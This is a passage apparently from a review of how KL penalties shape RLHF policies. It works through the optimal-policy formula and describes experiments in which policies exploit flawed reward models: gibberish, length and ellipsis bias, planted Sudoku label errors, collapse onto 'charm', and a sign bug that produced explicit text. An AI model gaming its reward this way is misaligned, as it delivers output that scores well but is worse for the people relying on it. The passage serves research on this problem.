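The formula is easier to read as a comparison between two texts, a and b:

log[π*(a)/π*(b)] = log[ρ(a)/ρ(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)]/β

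Halving β doubles the influence of the scores and leaves the influence of the reference model unchanged. As β approaches 0, even a small difference in score outweighs a huge difference in probability, and the best policy puts all its weight on the highest-scoring text. This happens even if that text is very unlikely under the reference model, because a language model gives every string some probability.

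### A sudden switch

Suppose a model can continue a story in only three ways. A neutral continuation has a probability of 0.9 under the reference model and a reward of 0. A warm, fluent one has a probability of 0.1 and a reward of 2. A string of gibberish has a probability of 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion, but the scorer mistakenly gives it a reward of 8. The best policies are then:

| β | Neutral | Warm | Gibberish | Average reward | KL divergence in nats |
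|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 0.0000002% | 0.90 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 86% | 0.0001% | 1.72 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 1% | 98% | 0.5% | 2.01 | 2.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.2% | 79% | 21% | 3.25 | 7.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.0004% | 0.9% | 99% | 7.94 | 27.3 |

Weakening the penalty from a β of 1 to 0.3 does what a developer would want, since the warm continuation replaces the neutral one. Weakening it a little further ruins the policy by replacing the warm text with gibberish, and the two are equally likely at a β of about 0.237. The average reward keeps rising as β falls, even as the text turns to gibberish.

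The switch happens because β sets how many points the penalty subtracts for each nat of KL divergence. Always writing the warm text gives a divergence of 2.3 nats, and always writing the gibberish gives 27.6. At β = 0.3, the gibberish gets a reward of 8 points and a penalty of 8.3, while the warm text gets a reward of 2 and a penalty of 0.7, so the warm text scores higher. At β = 0.2, the penalty on the gibberish falls to 5.5, which leaves it with 2.5 points, compared with 1.5 for the warm text.

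Setting a target for the KL divergence instead of fixing β wouldn't necessarily help. With a target of 10 nats, the best policy in this example would write gibberish about a third of the time, because the divergence is an average and most of it can come from occasional, very strange texts.

A real model has far more than three texts to choose from. With a thousand gibberish strings like this one, the switch would come earlier, at a β of about 0.33, because their probabilities add up. Texts of intermediate quality would make the change more gradual. Even so, when Stiennon and colleagues halved β in 2020, their summarization policies moved five times as far, a fairly steep response.

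### How training gets there

Training may never reach the best policy, because a policy learns only from texts it has written. A text with a probability of one in a trillion has about a 1 in 500,000 chance of appearing in two million samples. With only these three continuations, training at β = 0.2 would most likely settle on the warm one without ever sampling the higher-scoring gibberish.

Real policies probably reach gibberish in small steps. A sentence with one odd but high-scoring word is not especially rare. Once the policy writes such sentences often, it also starts to sample sentences with two odd words, and so on. If this is right, the string a policy ends up with depends on its path through training. For example, the 2019 sentiment policy's "These These These" may be text that training happened to find rather than the highest-scoring text possible.

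The 2022 result with a yes-or-no sentiment reward needs a further explanation. As β approaches 0, the best policy for such a reward would write GPT-2's own positive texts in their original proportions. Because 17% of GPT-2's texts were positive, this policy would be about 1.8 nats from GPT-2, while the policy that repeated "charm" was 80 nats away.

A β of exactly 0 is different from a very small one, because any policy that always earns the reward is then equally good, whether it writes compliments or "charm". Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe what happens between two texts with equal rewards. If p₁ and p₂ are their current probabilities and V is the share of the policy's output that earns the reward, basic gradient training changes their ratio at a rate given by

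change in log(p₁/p₂) ∝ (p₁ − p₂)(1 − V)

When two texts earn the same reward, the more likely one pulls further ahead until nearly all the output earns the reward. An early lead, perhaps a lucky one, can end in the model collapsing onto one text.

### Why scorers overrate strange text

Some overrating comes from selection alone. If a score is true quality plus independent random noise, the texts with the highest scores will tend to be those with lucky noise. Gao and colleagues give the size of the effect for normally distributed quality and noise. A text whose score is s points above average is, on average, better than average by

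s × Var(quality)/[Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

If the two variances are equal, a text that scores 4 points above average is only 2 points better. This is regressional Goodhart, named after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. But under this kind of error, quality still rises with the score, though more slowly, so it can't explain why summaries eventually got worse.

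Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which a reward model relies on a pattern that holds in its training data but fails elsewhere. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model can learn to reward length itself, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after this stops helping. They had seen this in other experiments with InstructGPT's setup, where optimized policies wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better.

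Length is still a problem in newer methods that train a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), smaller models and models with smaller KL budgets relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training did not stop overoptimization and might have made it worse, so length is probably one of many features that a policy can exploit.

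In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2022), Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues planted errors in scorers to see how policies would respond. They used Sudoku because a program can check whether a grid is valid. A small model received the first 36 to 80 of the 81 numbers and had to write the rest. A classifier trained on valid and invalid grids then gave a reward from 0 to 1.

| Flaw in the classifier's training data | Classifier's accuracy on similar grids | Average reward in training | Valid grids |
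|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of a million grids were invalid but had the label "valid", and only these ended in 7 | 99.3% | Above 0.8 | Under 15% |
| 99.9% of invalid grids repeated a number in the last nine cells | 99.9% | 0.98 for grids without such repeats | 7% of grids without such repeats |
| Every grid ended in 1 | 96.5% | Above 0.8 | Under 10% |

In the first experiment, reinforcement learning amplified an error in 0.05% of the data until it affected most of the policy's output. About 85% of the policy's grids ended in 7, compared with 0.1% of correct answers. A model that only imitated the examples labeled valid, including the 500 bad ones, got 75% of its grids right.

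The last experiment isolates the effect of unfamiliar text. The classifier wrongly accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, like its training data, but 659 of 1,000 that ended in other numbers. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this, because the test grids also ended in 1.

Pang and colleagues used a KL penalty in these runs but generally chose the β that gave the highest reward. The results therefore don't show how much of this kind of text a better-chosen penalty would have prevented.

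Similar problems appeared in ordinary language tasks. In one run, a scorer judged each word of a translation from Chinese. Experts had marked 98.3% of the ellipses in the scorer's training data as free of errors, and during the policy's training, the share of its translations containing an ellipsis rose to more than three quarters. In another run, the policy favored the word "conduct" and wrote that a newspaper "has been able to conduct the military information". These runs used a KL coefficient of 0.1, which was apparently too low to prevent these problems.

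A classifier scored a third policy's summaries on whether they were faithful to the source articles. The classifier's training data had no summaries shorter than seven tokens, and more than 90% of the policy's summaries were one or two tokens long. A policy's outputs can therefore become too long or too short, depending on what the scorer has not learned to penalize.

### Randomness without a preference for language

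With an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty, the best policy becomes

π*(y|x) ∝ e^(r(x,y)/β)

The formula no longer includes the reference model. In the example with three continuations, the probability of gibberish at β = 1 is now 99.7%, compared with about two in a billion under the KL penalty.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also distinguishes a KL penalty toward a uniform distribution, which only makes the policy more random, from one toward a pretrained model, which also keeps the policy near that model's text. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10^113 strings of 24 tokens. The entropy bonus of 2019 produced varied gibberish because nearly all of these strings are nonsense.

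### One template for every prompt

The formula applies to each prompt separately, so a policy could in principle collapse onto a different text for each one. It will tend to give the same text everywhere if the score depends little on the prompt. In the 2019 sentiment task, words that made the classifier more certain after one excerpt presumably did so after most others. The reward model for Reddit summaries also took the post into account, so the summarization policy did best with a template it could adapt to each post.

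A KL penalty normally discourages a model from giving the same reply to every prompt, because a reply that suits one prompt is much less likely after another under the reference model. A weak penalty does little to prevent this.

Training also pushes the model toward a universal text because all prompts share its parameters. Li and colleagues measured this with a small transformer that learned to multiply single-digit numbers. The task had only 64 problems and 100 possible answers, so they could calculate every probability exactly. For each problem, their checker accepted the right answer and one planted wrong answer. They kept the number of planted errors fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

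Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up about 13% of the answers that earned a reward. When every problem had a different wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average, with large differences between runs. At a higher learning rate, it rose by 60 percentage points. When each problem had its own copy of the network, it no longer mattered whether the problems shared a wrong answer.

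Rewarding a model for an answer to one problem also makes it more likely to give that answer to other problems. Each time a checker rejects the answer, it becomes less likely again. An answer that is rewarded on every problem is never pushed back down. Something similar plausibly happened with the sentiment policy's string, although two-digit answers are very different from prose.

This also helps explain why Pang and colleagues' accurate classifiers did so much damage. The kind of error a scorer makes can matter more than how often it makes errors. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed equally many errors from a checker. One removed the wrong answer that all problems shared, and the other removed wrong answers specific to single problems. Final accuracy was higher after removing the shared answer, by 8 points at one learning rate and 38 at another.

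### The penalty as a prior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula for the best policy as Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief in light of evidence. The reference model is the prior, e^(r/β) is the evidence, and the best policy is the updated belief, or posterior. Maximizing J is the same as minimizing the KL divergence from the policy to this posterior, which is a standard way to approximate Bayesian inference.

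On this view, reward maximization alone is the wrong goal for a language model because it favors producing only the single best text. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would be a problem even with a perfect reward, because nobody wants a model that can write only one thing. Collapse is therefore a separate problem from errors in the score. A policy could collapse into repeating one good sentence without exploiting any error. The 2019 policy with an entropy bonus did exploit errors in the classifier, but its output didn't collapse completely.

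In the Bayesian reading, β also sets how much weight the evidence gets. Halving β squares e^(r/β), which is like counting the same evidence twice. In the example with three continuations, writing gibberish at β = 0.2 is a correct inference from bad evidence given far too much weight. The prior explains why a penalized policy stays fluent, but it can't correct the scorer's errors.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β. It also doesn't explain why the reward in Anthropic's experiments rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

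Later papers have mostly adopted the mathematics, with some disagreement about what it guarantees. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* agrees that the pressure to collapse comes from maximizing average reward and that the penalty only opposes it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a KL penalty prevents collapse because the best policy gives every possible output some probability. This guarantee is weak in practice. At β = 0.2, all three continuations in the example still have some probability, but the gibberish has 99%.

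A penalty that keeps a model close to its prior also preserves the prior's mistakes. When each multiplication problem had a different planted error, Li and colleagues' model reached 97.8% accuracy without a penalty. With a penalty weight (β) of 0.3, wrong answers kept their original share of the accepted answers, and accuracy fell to 82.1%.

### A penalty or an early stop

The formula doesn't include the true quality of the text. By this formula, the best policy for a given KL divergence is the one with the highest score, whether it gets that score by writing well or by exploiting the scorer. A penalty that moves a policy closer to this optimum could therefore raise the score without improving the text.

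This is why the penalty acted like stopping training early in Gao and colleagues' experiments. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with a penalty scored higher on the smaller reward models used in training, but no higher on the 6-billion-parameter reward model that stood in for human judgment.

They also fitted curves to true quality. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b as constants that depend on the reward model, the curves are

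best-of-N sampling: quality = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: quality = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a describes the early improvement, and b describes the later decline. For best-of-N sampling, quality peaks at d = a/(2b). Larger reward models had a smaller b, so a policy could move further before its text got worse. A larger policy started out better, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one's.

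The comparison with early stopping is hard to reconcile with the poor ratings that Ouyang and colleagues reported for InstructGPT without a penalty, unless that run went on too long. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also notes that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence. But someone has to know when to stop, and *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used an automatic detector of reward hacking to decide. With a standard reward model, GPT-4 rated the results of stopping this way above those of a KL penalty.

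Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for how much more training data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the possible improvement in true quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Beyond a KL budget of about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, moving further from the reference model brings no more improvement and risks overoptimization. Because the budget grows logarithmically, going from 5,000 comparisons to 60,000 would raise it by only about 2.5 nats. The rule fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons well, but these used best-of-N sampling and direct reweighting of the model's outputs. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so the rule doesn't give a budget for PPO.

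*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' design with newer models. When the judge gave a score without reasoning first, every policy eventually exploited it. Larger judges only delayed this, and adding a KL penalty did not prevent it. Policies trained with judges that reasoned first also scored well with the stronger model used as the ground truth. But the strongest of these policies had learned one misleading style of response, which it used across about a hundred examples the researchers checked. A large model is therefore an imperfect substitute for human judgment, and Gao and colleagues' 2022 curves share this limitation.

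Some researchers have concluded that a policy's distance from its starting point is the wrong thing to control. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that limiting this distance still means maximizing a flawed reward, just over fewer policies, and that it is better to correct the reward.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) instead steer the policy away from sharp peaks in the score, because if two very similar texts get very different scores, at least one of the scores is probably wrong. Their method did better than a KL penalty on several tasks. They also got better Reddit summaries by resetting the reference model during training, although Wu and colleagues had worried that a changing reference model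 would preserve bad habits in book summaries. Their theory assumes continuous outputs, which text doesn't have, and doesn't cover errors that affect a whole region of similar texts.

### Rare texts with enormous scores

A policy that stays very close to the reference model is not necessarily safe, although Gao and colleagues' curves might suggest that it is. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that its safety depends on how quickly extreme scores become rare. If the probability of a score exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, the distribution of scores is heavy-tailed, and a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

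It does so by writing extremely high-scoring texts very rarely. Suppose the reference model's chance of writing a text that scores above t is t⁻³. Texts scoring above 10,000 then have a probability of one in a trillion. A policy that writes one of them once in a thousand attempts, and otherwise behaves normally, gains about 10 points or more of average reward. Its KL divergence is approximately

0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻¹²) ≈ 0.02 nats

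If the chance of exceeding t were e⁻ᵗ instead, which is not heavy-tailed, the same gain would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats. In the heavy-tailed case, the average reward rises enormously, but 999 of every 1,000 texts are no better than before. The formula for the best policy also does not apply in that case, because the sum Z is infinite for every β.

A weaker penalty can also improve true quality. Kwa and colleagues proved that the best policy's true quality grows without limit as β approaches 0 if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit.

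They then tested two open reward models on random strings of tokens and one of them on ordinary model output. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one result was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, so it can't rule out a heavy tail.

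The drop in quality that Gao and colleagues saw is puzzling if reward models have light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues think it probably happened because errors and quality are not independent, so features that wrongly raise the reward also tend to make the text worse. Strings of adverbs and misspelled pleas for help are consistent with this.

The early samples do not look like catastrophic Goodhart. Those policies wrote bad text nearly every time and had a KL divergence of tens or hundreds of nats from the original model, whereas the theorem describes a policy that almost always behaves normally. The "charm" policy's reward also had a maximum of 1, and catastrophic Goodhart cannot happen when the reward is bounded.

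*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, a related measure that more heavily penalizes large increases in the probability of rare texts. It proves that capping the Rényi divergence limits how far the reward can rise for some heavy-tailed scores, but the guarantee does not cover tails as heavy as t⁻³.

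## Did fluency or cooperativeness fail first?

Neither fluency nor cooperativeness failed first in every experiment. When Ziegler and colleagues trained for sentiment without a penalty, the policy had lost both by the time they sampled from it. The heavily optimized summaries that Stiennon and colleagues published had broken spelling and grammar but usually stayed on topic. Lewis and colleagues' negotiation models kept writing readable English while people increasingly refused to make deals with them. The order seems to depend on which qualities the reward and the anchor protect, but few experiments measured both fluency and cooperativeness at more than one or two points.

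### Measuring the two failures

A text is fluent if it is grammatical and readable, regardless of its content. Raters can score fluency directly. Automatic measures such as perplexity are less reliable because unusual content also affects them.

Cooperativeness covers at least three things that can fail separately:

- Responsiveness is whether the text fits the prompt or conversation. Raters can score how related a reply is, and researchers can check whether the output changes when the prompt does.
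- Faithfulness is whether the text reports its source correctly. For summaries, the measure is an accuracy check. For descriptions of images, it is how often a person can pick out the right image.
- Willingness to agree is the share of negotiations that end in a deal.

Stiennon and colleagues had labelers rate summaries from 1 to 7 for coherence (how easy the summary is to read on its own), accuracy (whether the post supports its statements) and coverage (how much of the important information it includes). In one post, someone forgot to give their boss their schedule and so got no shifts that week. A supervised model wrote that the person had "been scheduled for the wrong week", and its summary received 7 for coherence but 5 for accuracy.

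The paper prints ratings for 21 summaries, some written by people, of three Reddit posts. Of these, 19 have the top score for coherence but only 7 have it for coverage, so coverage had much more room to improve. Training on human feedback improved coverage in particular, so moderate optimization made the summaries more cooperative before anything failed. The summaries from the KL 250 model have no such ratings.

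To find out which failed first, researchers would ideally rate fluency and cooperativeness at many checkpoints of one run and see which fell below its starting level at a smaller KL divergence. The published experiments mostly compare finished runs with different penalties. They can show which quality fails first as the penalty gets weaker, but that may not be the one that fails earlier in training.

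A quality may also seem to fail first because its measure is more precise. A program can compute perplexity on thousands of texts and detect a tiny change. But with about 250 negotiations per agent, the agreement rate has to fall by about 8 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

### The experiments side by side

| Experiment | Anchor | Reward | Fluency | Cooperativeness | Evidence on order |
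|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story continuations, 2019 | None | Product-review classifier | Lost | Lost; same text after every prompt | Endpoint only |
| Film reviews, 2022 | None, but little training | Film-review classifier | Somewhat worse | Praise regardless of the film | Several penalties, then a large jump to none |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Very weak KL penalty | Model of human preferences | Spelling and grammar broken | Topic mostly kept, events often wrong | Overall preference at several penalties, samples from one |
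| Chatbots, 2019 and 2020 | None | Mostly users' reactions | Poor | Poor | Ratings with and without a penalty |
| Negotiation, 2017 | Frozen partner and supervised updates | Points won | Little changed | Fewer deals with people | Endpoint only |
| Negotiation with rollouts alone, 2017 | Only the supervised model's own sentences | Expected points | Unchanged | Possibly fewer deals with people | Endpoint only |
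| Translation game, 2019 | None | Partner's correct translation | Badly damaged | Partner did better, but much content was lost | Final scores under several rewards |
| Scene descriptions, 2020 | None | Partner's correct choice | Badly damaged | People understood less | Results with and without a penalty |

The 2019 gibberish can't show which failed first, but milder sentiment runs suggest that responsiveness fails before grammar. The 2019 policy that was trained with a classifier and kept its KL penalty, and the 2022 film-review policy that had no penalty, both wrote mostly readable sentences but sometimes ignored the text they were continuing.

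All eight overoptimized summaries have broken spelling, but about half keep the main event, such as a girlfriend still talking to her ex. The others change what happened. One turns someone who had lost their job and wanted the motivation to find another into a "kid" who keeps putting off the search, "citing medical reasons". Because all the samples come from one policy, they don't show whether the spelling or the facts failed first.

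The negotiation results come closest to separating the form of language from its use. Lewis and colleagues had each agent rank 2,083 human messages and recorded the average position of the message a person had sent. It was 522 for the supervised agent and nearly the same, 518, after reinforcement learning, but 844 with rollouts alone. The agent with rollouts alone could send only sentences generated by the supervised model, so rollouts changed which messages it preferred.

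Agreement with people fell by about 4 percentage points with rollouts alone, which could be chance if the team ran one conversation for each of its 252 test scenarios. It fell by 19 points for the agent that combined rollouts with reinforcement learning, which is much too large a drop to be chance with that many conversations.

The evidence that the negotiators trained by reinforcement learning stayed fluent is mostly indirect. It consists of the small rise in perplexity, the published conversations and their ability to negotiate with people at all. The team manually checked new sentences from the supervised model instead. That model copied 76% of its messages word for word from the training data, and nearly all the rest were fluent when read in isolation.

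Two experiments from 2020 measured fluency and cooperativeness in a starting model, a penalized policy and an unpenalized one, and their results suggest opposite orders of failure. In Lazaridou and colleagues' scene descriptions, training with a penalty barely changed the form but made the descriptions less useful to people, while training without it badly damaged the form. In the second chatbot study, fluency fell by about a point with the penalty and no further without it, while relatedness mostly held steady with the penalty but fell without it. Both comparisons are imprecise, so neither order is certain.

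### What neither the reward nor the anchor protects

The orders may differ because a quality fails first when neither the reward nor the anchor protects it. The reward protects a quality if losing it lowers the score, and the anchor does so by penalizing or preventing the loss.

The negotiators fit this pattern well. Agreement with the simulated partner, which the reward favored, rose during training. The reward did not include human reactions, and agreement with people fell. Supervised updates kept the sentences fluent.

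The translation game is a better test because Lee and colleagues added protections one at a time. Rewarding plausible English mainly restored function words, and nouns and verbs began to recover only when the reward also depended on the image.

In a similar comparison from the sentiment experiments, the policy trained on labelers' judgments fitted its scenes better than the one trained on the review classifier. This may be because Ziegler and colleagues told the labelers to consider the moods of the characters and narrator, which tied the reward to the scene.

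The summaries are harder to explain this way. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on summaries edited to swap the participants' roles. A model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the original higher 92.9% of the time, so it seemed to reward getting right who did what. Yet the KL 250 policy, trained against a reward model of that size, often got these facts wrong. The tested model was apparently a later version, but the result still suggests that a reward model can reward a quality in ordinary summaries and fail to reward it in strange ones.

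*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows this loss of protection in a small simulation. The policy chooses points on a plane, and the reward model learns from points near where the policy starts. As the policy moves away, the reward model becomes much worse at ranking pairs of the policy's choices. The true reward rises, then falls.

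Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, with more weight on those between texts that the current policy is likely to write. For a comparison between texts a and b, the basic weight is

w = [π(a)π(b)]/[ρ(a)ρ(b)]

On Reddit summaries, this raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a large reward model. But the gain is weak evidence that reweighting restored the lost protection. To keep the weights stable, the team raised them to the power of 0.001, so even a comparison that had become a million times less likely kept about 99% of its weight. They also changed the reference model between rounds, and in a separate test that change alone produced about two thirds of the improvement.

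Protection is therefore a useful explanation only if someone can measure it before training, on the kind of text the policy will end up writing. Otherwise the explanation is circular, because the only evidence that something was unprotected is that it broke.

It also leaves open which of two unprotected qualities fails first. The formula for the best policy suggests an answer. As β falls, a new kind of text becomes more likely than an old one when β drops below

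[r(new) − r(old)]/log[ρ(old)/ρ(new)]

The best policy switches from one kind of text to another when β falls below the gain in reward per nat of added improbability. Suppose a fitting, cheerful continuation has a probability of 0.1 under the reference model and a reward of 2. Fluent praise that ignores the scene has a probability of 0.0001 and a reward of 5, and gibberish has a probability of one in a trillion and a reward of 8. The best policy switches to irrelevant praise at a β of about 0.43 and to gibberish at about 0.16. Responsiveness fails first because fluent but irrelevant text is far more probable under the reference model than gibberish.

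If the scorer also checks the topic and gives irrelevant praise a reward of 0, the policy never switches to it. If badly written text that stays on topic has the same probability and reward as the gibberish had, the policy switches straight to that text at a β of about 0.24, and fluency fails first. This matches the contrast between the sentiment policies and the summarizer, but the numbers are invented, and real training may not follow the sequence of best policies.

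### Problems with the comparison

The experiments differ in their amount of training as well as their rewards and anchors. Lewis and colleagues trained their negotiator on only 4,086 simulated conversations, while Ziegler and colleagues' policies wrote two million continuations. The negotiator's English might have deteriorated with more training, despite its anchors.

The models also differed in which mistakes they could make. The negotiator chose from a list of whole words, and the team had replaced every word that appeared fewer than 20 times with an "unknown" token, so it could not have invented a spelling like "thoghtwise". GPT-2 builds words from smaller pieces and can write almost any string. Their vocabularies may therefore explain some of the difference in spelling between the negotiator and the summarizer.

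Fewer agreements may also reflect harder bargaining rather than a loss of ability or willingness to cooperate. The table compares the supervised agent with the one that combined reinforcement learning and rollouts, both negotiating with people. A deal is Pareto optimal if neither side could do better without the other doing worse.

| Measure | Supervised agent | Combined agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 5.3 turns | 7.2 turns |
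| Agent's score in completed deals | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| Person's score in completed deals | 7.6 | 7.1 |
| Pareto optimal deals | 66.2% | 82.4% |

The completed deals were more efficient than before and only slightly worse for the person, so most of people's losses came from negotiations that ended without a deal. That looks like tough bargaining by an agent whose partners could understand it. The agent's habit of writing "Deal" before making a counteroffer is better evidence of a failure to cooperate.

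Sentiment training can test only whether the policy responds to the prompt, a narrow kind of cooperativeness, because the task has no partner to bargain with and no source to summarize. The sentiment scorer doesn't measure even this. It may give a thoughtful reply and irrelevant praise the same score, so the reward curve doesn't show when the policy stopped responding to the prompt.

### Later replications

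Ackermann and colleagues varied the KL coefficient on the Reddit task with a one-billion-parameter model, using code from Huang and colleagues' 2024 reproduction of the original training. Huang and colleagues had suggested a coefficient of 0.05. The large reward model that stood in for human judgment scored the summaries higher with a somewhat weaker penalty of 0.03. But a single overall score can't show whether fluency or faithfulness changed first.

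The paper's sample summaries compare training methods, not KL values. Several are readable but wrong. In one post, a woman asks whether to buy her boyfriend a rare video game, but the PPO summary says that he "has very expensive game for his collection". In another, a dog has probably eaten chocolate from a desk and is "acting fine". The summary from a model trained with DPO, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, says that the owner left the chocolate out for the dog and that "She's not acting like she's acting normally".

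A model trained with a third method, a reweighted version of DPO, ended its summary of the dog post with "What do I do?" three times in a row, which resembles the exaggerated pleas for help in the 2020 summaries. The factual errors are consistent with faithfulness failing before fluency, but small supervised models also make such errors, so reinforcement learning may not have caused them.

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, also varied the KL coefficient, on Reddit summaries and on replies to users. They compared PPO with a new method that defines the Q-value of a token as

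Q = β log(π/ρ) + V

Here π and ρ are the token's probabilities under the policy and the reference model, and V is the estimated value of the text so far. Training the Q-values therefore changes the policy directly. The two methods reached similar rewards at similar KL divergences, but GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, preferred the new method's text at every coefficient tested. Policies with similar rewards and KL divergences can apparently still differ in quality, though the test used only 32 prompts per task and the margins of error were wide.

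These verdicts don't show which failed first either. Each compares the two methods at the same coefficient, so it can't show how either method's text changed as the penalty weakened. For summaries, the judge also combined accuracy, coverage and coherence into one preference. A more informative test would compare each policy with the starting model and rate each quality separately, as Stiennon and colleagues did for their ordinary summaries.

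## What do the failures show about the role of the pretrained model?

The pretrained model gave the early policies their fluent English, but it did not make them behave well. In 2019, for example, a software bug caused one of Ziegler and colleagues' models to learn to write fluent text that broke the labelers' rules as badly as possible. Several groups have since trained language models without a KL penalty. Some of these models write well, apparently because their rewards are hard to exploit, but others produce reasoning that can be hard for people to follow.

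### Three readings of the evidence

The early failures fit at least three accounts of what the pretrained model contributes.

The selection reading holds that the pretrained model already contains the good behavior and feedback only makes it more frequent. The best argument for this is how little feedback some early models needed. The 2019 sentiment policy learned from 5,000 choices among four texts. Each choice carries at most 2 bits, so the labelers supplied at most 10,000 bits, about as much as 1,250 characters of text, which is far too little to teach a network English or storytelling. The formula for the best policy also supports this reading, since that policy only reweights what the reference model would write.

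On the range reading, good behavior comes from the labelers through the reward model, and the KL penalty only keeps the policy on text that the reward model can score reliably. The best early evidence is the 2020 summarization work by Stiennon and colleagues. Their policy could move 18 nats from its starting model without harming its summaries once they had trained the reward model on summaries from policies that far away. By contrast, an earlier reward model gave high scores to nonsense at 250 nats.

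Both deserve less credit under the light-training reading, which is that early training worked because the policies had not changed much. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, and the film-review policy of 2022 stayed mostly readable without a penalty after a short run with small updates. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, describes a more recent case. DeepSeek used rewards based on preferences only for the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last round of training, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming problems.

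The readings differ in what they predict when β, the weight of the KL penalty, falls.

| Reading | Prediction as β falls | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The policy loses good qualities that the reward does not favor, even if every score is correct | Good behavior that the pretrained model almost never showed |
| Range | Nothing goes wrong until the policy reaches text that the reward model misjudges | Failure under a reward that is accurate for the policy's own text |
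| Light training | Damage depends on how far the policy moves, whatever the reward | A policy that trains for a long time, moves very far and still writes well |

More than one reading can be partly true. For instance, InstructGPT's poor ratings without a penalty fit all three if that training run was long enough.

### The bug that reversed the reward

Ziegler and colleagues describe a code change that introduced a bug. It reversed the sign of the reward, so the model was rewarded more for text that the reward model scored badly. They say this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the model still stayed close to natural language.

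This sounds contradictory, because reversing a penalty should turn it into a bonus for moving away. The likeliest explanation is that the bug reversed the KL term twice. Reversing the whole penalized reward, r − β log(π/ρ), gives −r + β log(π/ρ), which favors both low scores and text that the pretrained model would not write. If the code also reversed the KL term separately, the result was

R = −r − β log(π/ρ)

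The penalty then worked normally, and only the goal had changed. The best policy for this reward is proportional to ρ(y|x)e^(−r(x,y)/β), which is the usual formula with the sign of r reversed, so it favors text with low reward under r.

The labelers' instructions determined what "bad" meant, and they required labelers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when continuing an innocent excerpt. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They later suggested giving labelers something like the Andon cord that Toyota factory workers can pull to stop the production line.

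A modest KL divergence is enough for such a change. If a fraction p of the reference model's texts are of a certain kind, a policy can write only that kind with a KL divergence of just log(1/p) nats from the reference model. For example, if one in a thousand of GPT-2's continuations were sexually explicit, a policy that wrote nothing else could have a divergence of 6.9 nats, well within the 10 nats that the team normally allowed for sentiment.

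The bug complicates the selection reading because the pretrained model supplied the offensive text as readily as the cheerful text. It is better to think of the pretrained model as supplying a range of behavior, good and bad. The light-training reading has a problem too, since the model's behavior changed completely while its language stayed close to normal.

The range reading explains this result better. The penalty kept the policy on text that the reward model could judge. The reward model had correctly learned that labelers disliked explicit content, so reversing its scores produced text that really was bad. However, this was a single accidental run, and the team published no samples or measurements from it.

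### A more cautious reward model

If the KL penalty matters only because reward models misjudge unfamiliar text, a better reward model should make it unnecessary. Xu, Kang and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025). Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and tries to remove its undeserved high scores.

In each round, a supervised model writes 64 summaries of a post, and a program picks the one with the highest score. PET then adjusts the reward model to reduce

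(score of the chosen summaries) − (score of typical summaries) + w × (error in predicting labelers' choices)

The weight w controls how much the human comparisons matter. If a summary scored well only because of a mistake, training can lower its score while the reward model still fits the labelers' comparisons. But lowering the score of a summary that resembles ones labelers preferred would make the model's predictions worse, so that score tends to stay high.

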